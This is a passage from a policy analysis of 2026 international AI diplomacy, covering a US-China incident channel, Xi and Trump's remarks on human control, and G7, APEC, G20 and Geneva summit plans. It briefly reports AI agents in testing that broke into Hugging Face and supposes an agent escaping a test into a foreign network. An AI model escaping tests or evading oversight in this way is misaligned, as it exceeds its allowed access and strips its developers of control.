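The American term could mislead readers who know the research literature, where superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. In the White House text, "SI" is another name for AI, so an "SI incident" need not involve a system that people can no longer control.

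In the wording quoted above, the US and Chinese governments did not name loss of control, explain how it could arise or call it severe. They mentioned "risks" and "incidents" without giving an example, and did not refer to the break-in at Hugging Face. On the fourth question, they did give themselves follow-up work, but left its subject open. The Seoul ministers had described the danger carefully but made no one responsible for following up.

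Arab48 also noted that the White House had not said how the channel would work, which agencies would run it or which incidents would call for its use. It reported that China had emphasised keeping advanced systems under human supervision, while Trump opposed new rules that might slow development but accepted that American authorities could step in when necessary.

### What would count as an incident

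Whether the channel covers loss of control depends on how officials define an incident. The definitions discussed in public have come from outside experts, and neither government has adopted them.

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He said both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

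Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack by an AI system that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI.

Under Triolo's definition, a government would report an agent that had escaped from a test and entered a foreign network, even if the agent had done no damage. Under Chan's, the government might report nothing until someone had been hurt or had lost a lot of money. Triolo's is better suited to detecting loss of control early, but it would require governments to admit to embarrassing failures at their leading companies. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, listed other possibilities, including a stolen model and a market crash, which have little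 to do with control.

A notification threshold would be narrower than the risk thresholds promised in Seoul. It would apply after something had gone wrong, whereas the ministers wanted to identify dangerous models before they caused harm.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that the two countries' relationship could allow. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

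### November: two accounts of human control

On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said American and Chinese officials had held technical-level conversations on AI safeguards. "We don't have anything to announce on it," he added, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*. He expected the subject to be raised at the coming meetings of Asia-Pacific leaders and the G20.

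Bessent gave more detail in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, which Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported the next day. He said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but The Straits Times quotes much the same words.

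In Seoul, ministers had discussed testing models before release. "Human judgment" is harder to interpret. It could mean that people should prevent a system from evading its overseers, or only that they should not leave important decisions to a machine that works as intended.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control".

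Xi's remark was the closest that any leader's reported words in the US-China talks came to the Seoul ministers' concern. It was not limited to weapons or misuse. He named the goal rather than the danger, and did not explain how people might lose control or describe the consequences as severe. But he asked for joint work on the subject, two years after Chinese delegates had reportedly dismissed it in Switzerland.

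The next day, Bessent described something narrower on CNBC, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report, quotes two versions from the same interview. In one, the rule covers "any military decisions"; in the other, "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved, which would leave many smaller decisions to machines.

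Such a rule goes further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear command because it also covers conventional forces. But it addresses what commanders delegate to AI, so an army could follow it while an AI agent evaded its developer's oversight in a laboratory. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council said that without clearly defined limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. That reliance is closer to passive loss of control than to the evasion described in Seoul.

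VOA also reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the understanding. Outsiders therefore have an American official's recollection and a Chinese summary, which differ in scope. Xi may have made a broad remark while agreeing to a narrow rule, or each government may have emphasised the part it liked. It is also unclear whether the leaders' meeting counted as the November exchange that both sides had promised.

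Trump's public remarks in Shenzhen are mixed evidence. He opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, which he called "almost completely good". He also said that "we have to watch it" because it had some bad elements. The "control" he opposed was control by regulators, so he would not necessarily object to a sentence about AI escaping its overseers.

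Other Americans were asking for much more. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay published on 22 November that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they were. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. VOA covered both alongside the Shenzhen understanding, but neither Wang nor Ansari was speaking for the government, and Washington has offered Beijing nothing close to a ban.

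### The G7, APEC and the G20

G7 leaders returned to frontier AI at their summit in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026, a year after issuing a statement on AI and prosperity. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, they cited "the rapid advancement of capabilities of frontier artificial intelligence models" and asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and potential risks. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported that these officials would study the effects on financial stability, productivity and labour markets.

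The leaders clearly answered the fourth question by saying who should do the work, but that work concerns the economy. They made the request in a statement about economic growth, so finance ministers were the obvious people to ask. A minister who wanted to bring up systems that evade human oversight would have to argue that those systems threatened the banks.

Access to American models also took up much of the leaders' attention. The week before, Trump had told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models, citing national security, and the leaders discussed exempting "trusted partners". Emmanuel Macron, the host, said Washington feared that others could use the models to attack it or its allies, which is a concern about misuse. He also said regulation had become "imperative" because of AI's impact on democracies and societies, according to Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's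 AI talks*.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the leaders on the last day. Sam Altman of OpenAI told them, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." The G7 Research Group, which tracks G7 leaders' commitments, judged that digital commitments made up a smaller share of the summit's total than before but were more substantial. It said the session with the companies was about access to frontier models and cooperation on cyberterrorism and threats to national security.

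Five months later, on 9 November, France brought "safety" back into a title with the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Its opening sentence reaffirms a "shared interest and common responsibility" in building advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all".

This is a change of vocabulary for a government whose envoy had said that "safety" keeps people from being on the front foot. The title also pairs safety with security, whereas Britain had replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name. Still, the opening sentence uses "safe" as the Paris statement of 2025 did, to describe a quality that AI should have, without identifying what could go wrong.

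At the APEC meeting in Shenzhen, Chen Xu of China, who chaired the senior officials, said members had reached "an important consensus" on AI-related issues and were focused on safe deployment and responsible application (AsiaOne, *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*, 2026). Two days later, the leaders adopted the *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook* (Xinhua, 2026).

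*APEC to combat online fraud and AI-enabled crime*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, quotes the APEC leaders' passage on digital risks. The leaders encouraged economies to address data breaches, online scams and "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies for malicious purposes". The passage mentions only deliberate misuse of these technologies, whereas the Bletchley Declaration referred to harm "either deliberate or unintentional". Xi raised human control with Trump on the same day, so China was discussing it at least in a smaller setting.

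The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026. Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, Washington would press members not to establish new bodies to oversee AI. In early September, the Commerce Department and Michael Kratsios's science and technology office hosted a two-day meeting of G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The ministers agreed on a joint text, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026).

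A government could accept wording like paragraph 1.4, which described a danger without creating an institution, while opposing any international body to deal with that danger. Kratsios's attack on "safety and speculative risks" in New Delhi suggests that his office would dislike both the wording and the bodies, but the White House official warned only about the bodies.

G20 leaders are to meet near Miami on 14 and 15 December. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* reports that the American G20 presidency has cut sixteen working groups to four tracks and treats AI mainly as an innovation issue. Leaders may also fail to agree a joint text for reasons unrelated to AI. The Rio Times' *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*, an article by an automated newsroom, reported that foreign ministers could not agree a communiqué in October, and that Rubio blamed disagreement over wars. The United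 States instead issued a chair's statement, which does not need other members' consent.

### Plans for Geneva

In July 2026, Switzerland set out the dates and priorities of its summit, and Geneva hosted the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Albert Rösti, the Swiss environment minister, told the Dialogue that AI governance must put people at the centre. He called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). These principles concern whose interests AI should serve and who should take part in governing it, and neither requires a view on whether AI might evade its overseers.

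The Geneva AI Summit is scheduled for 21 and 22 June 2027, back to back with AI for Good, an annual UN event on practical uses of AI. Rösti gave it two priorities in a speech that week: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and "the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI", in the words of NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*.

Neither priority mentions loss of control. The second brings back the word "safe", which the New Delhi Declaration avoided, but applies it to the use of AI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so a programme limited to safe use would not cover the year's clearest example of loss of control. However, Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* also lists "reliable and responsible development" among the priorities, under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust",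 and organisers could fit a session on control under that heading.

Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026) reports that Swiss officials have also said they want to build on the outcomes of all four earlier summits. Those outcomes include the Seoul ministerial statement, which Switzerland endorsed, so Swiss drafters have a precedent if they want one. But the endorsement is weak evidence of what they will do, because France and India also endorsed the statement and then hosted summits whose declarations left out loss of control.

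The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the physicist who led the research organisation CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate for the summit, responsible for putting its objectives into practice. The government expects to spend about 6 million Swiss francs and says sponsors will not have undue influence. The published plans cover the date, themes and budget but do not describe a draft declaration or a procedure for negotiating one.

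Swiss officials have put the most emphasis on establishing "stable and effective processes" for international discussion of AI governance. This aim could bring them into conflict with Washington sooner than a sentence on loss of control would, because a lasting process needs some kind of organisation to run it, and the United States has been asking other governments not to create new ones.
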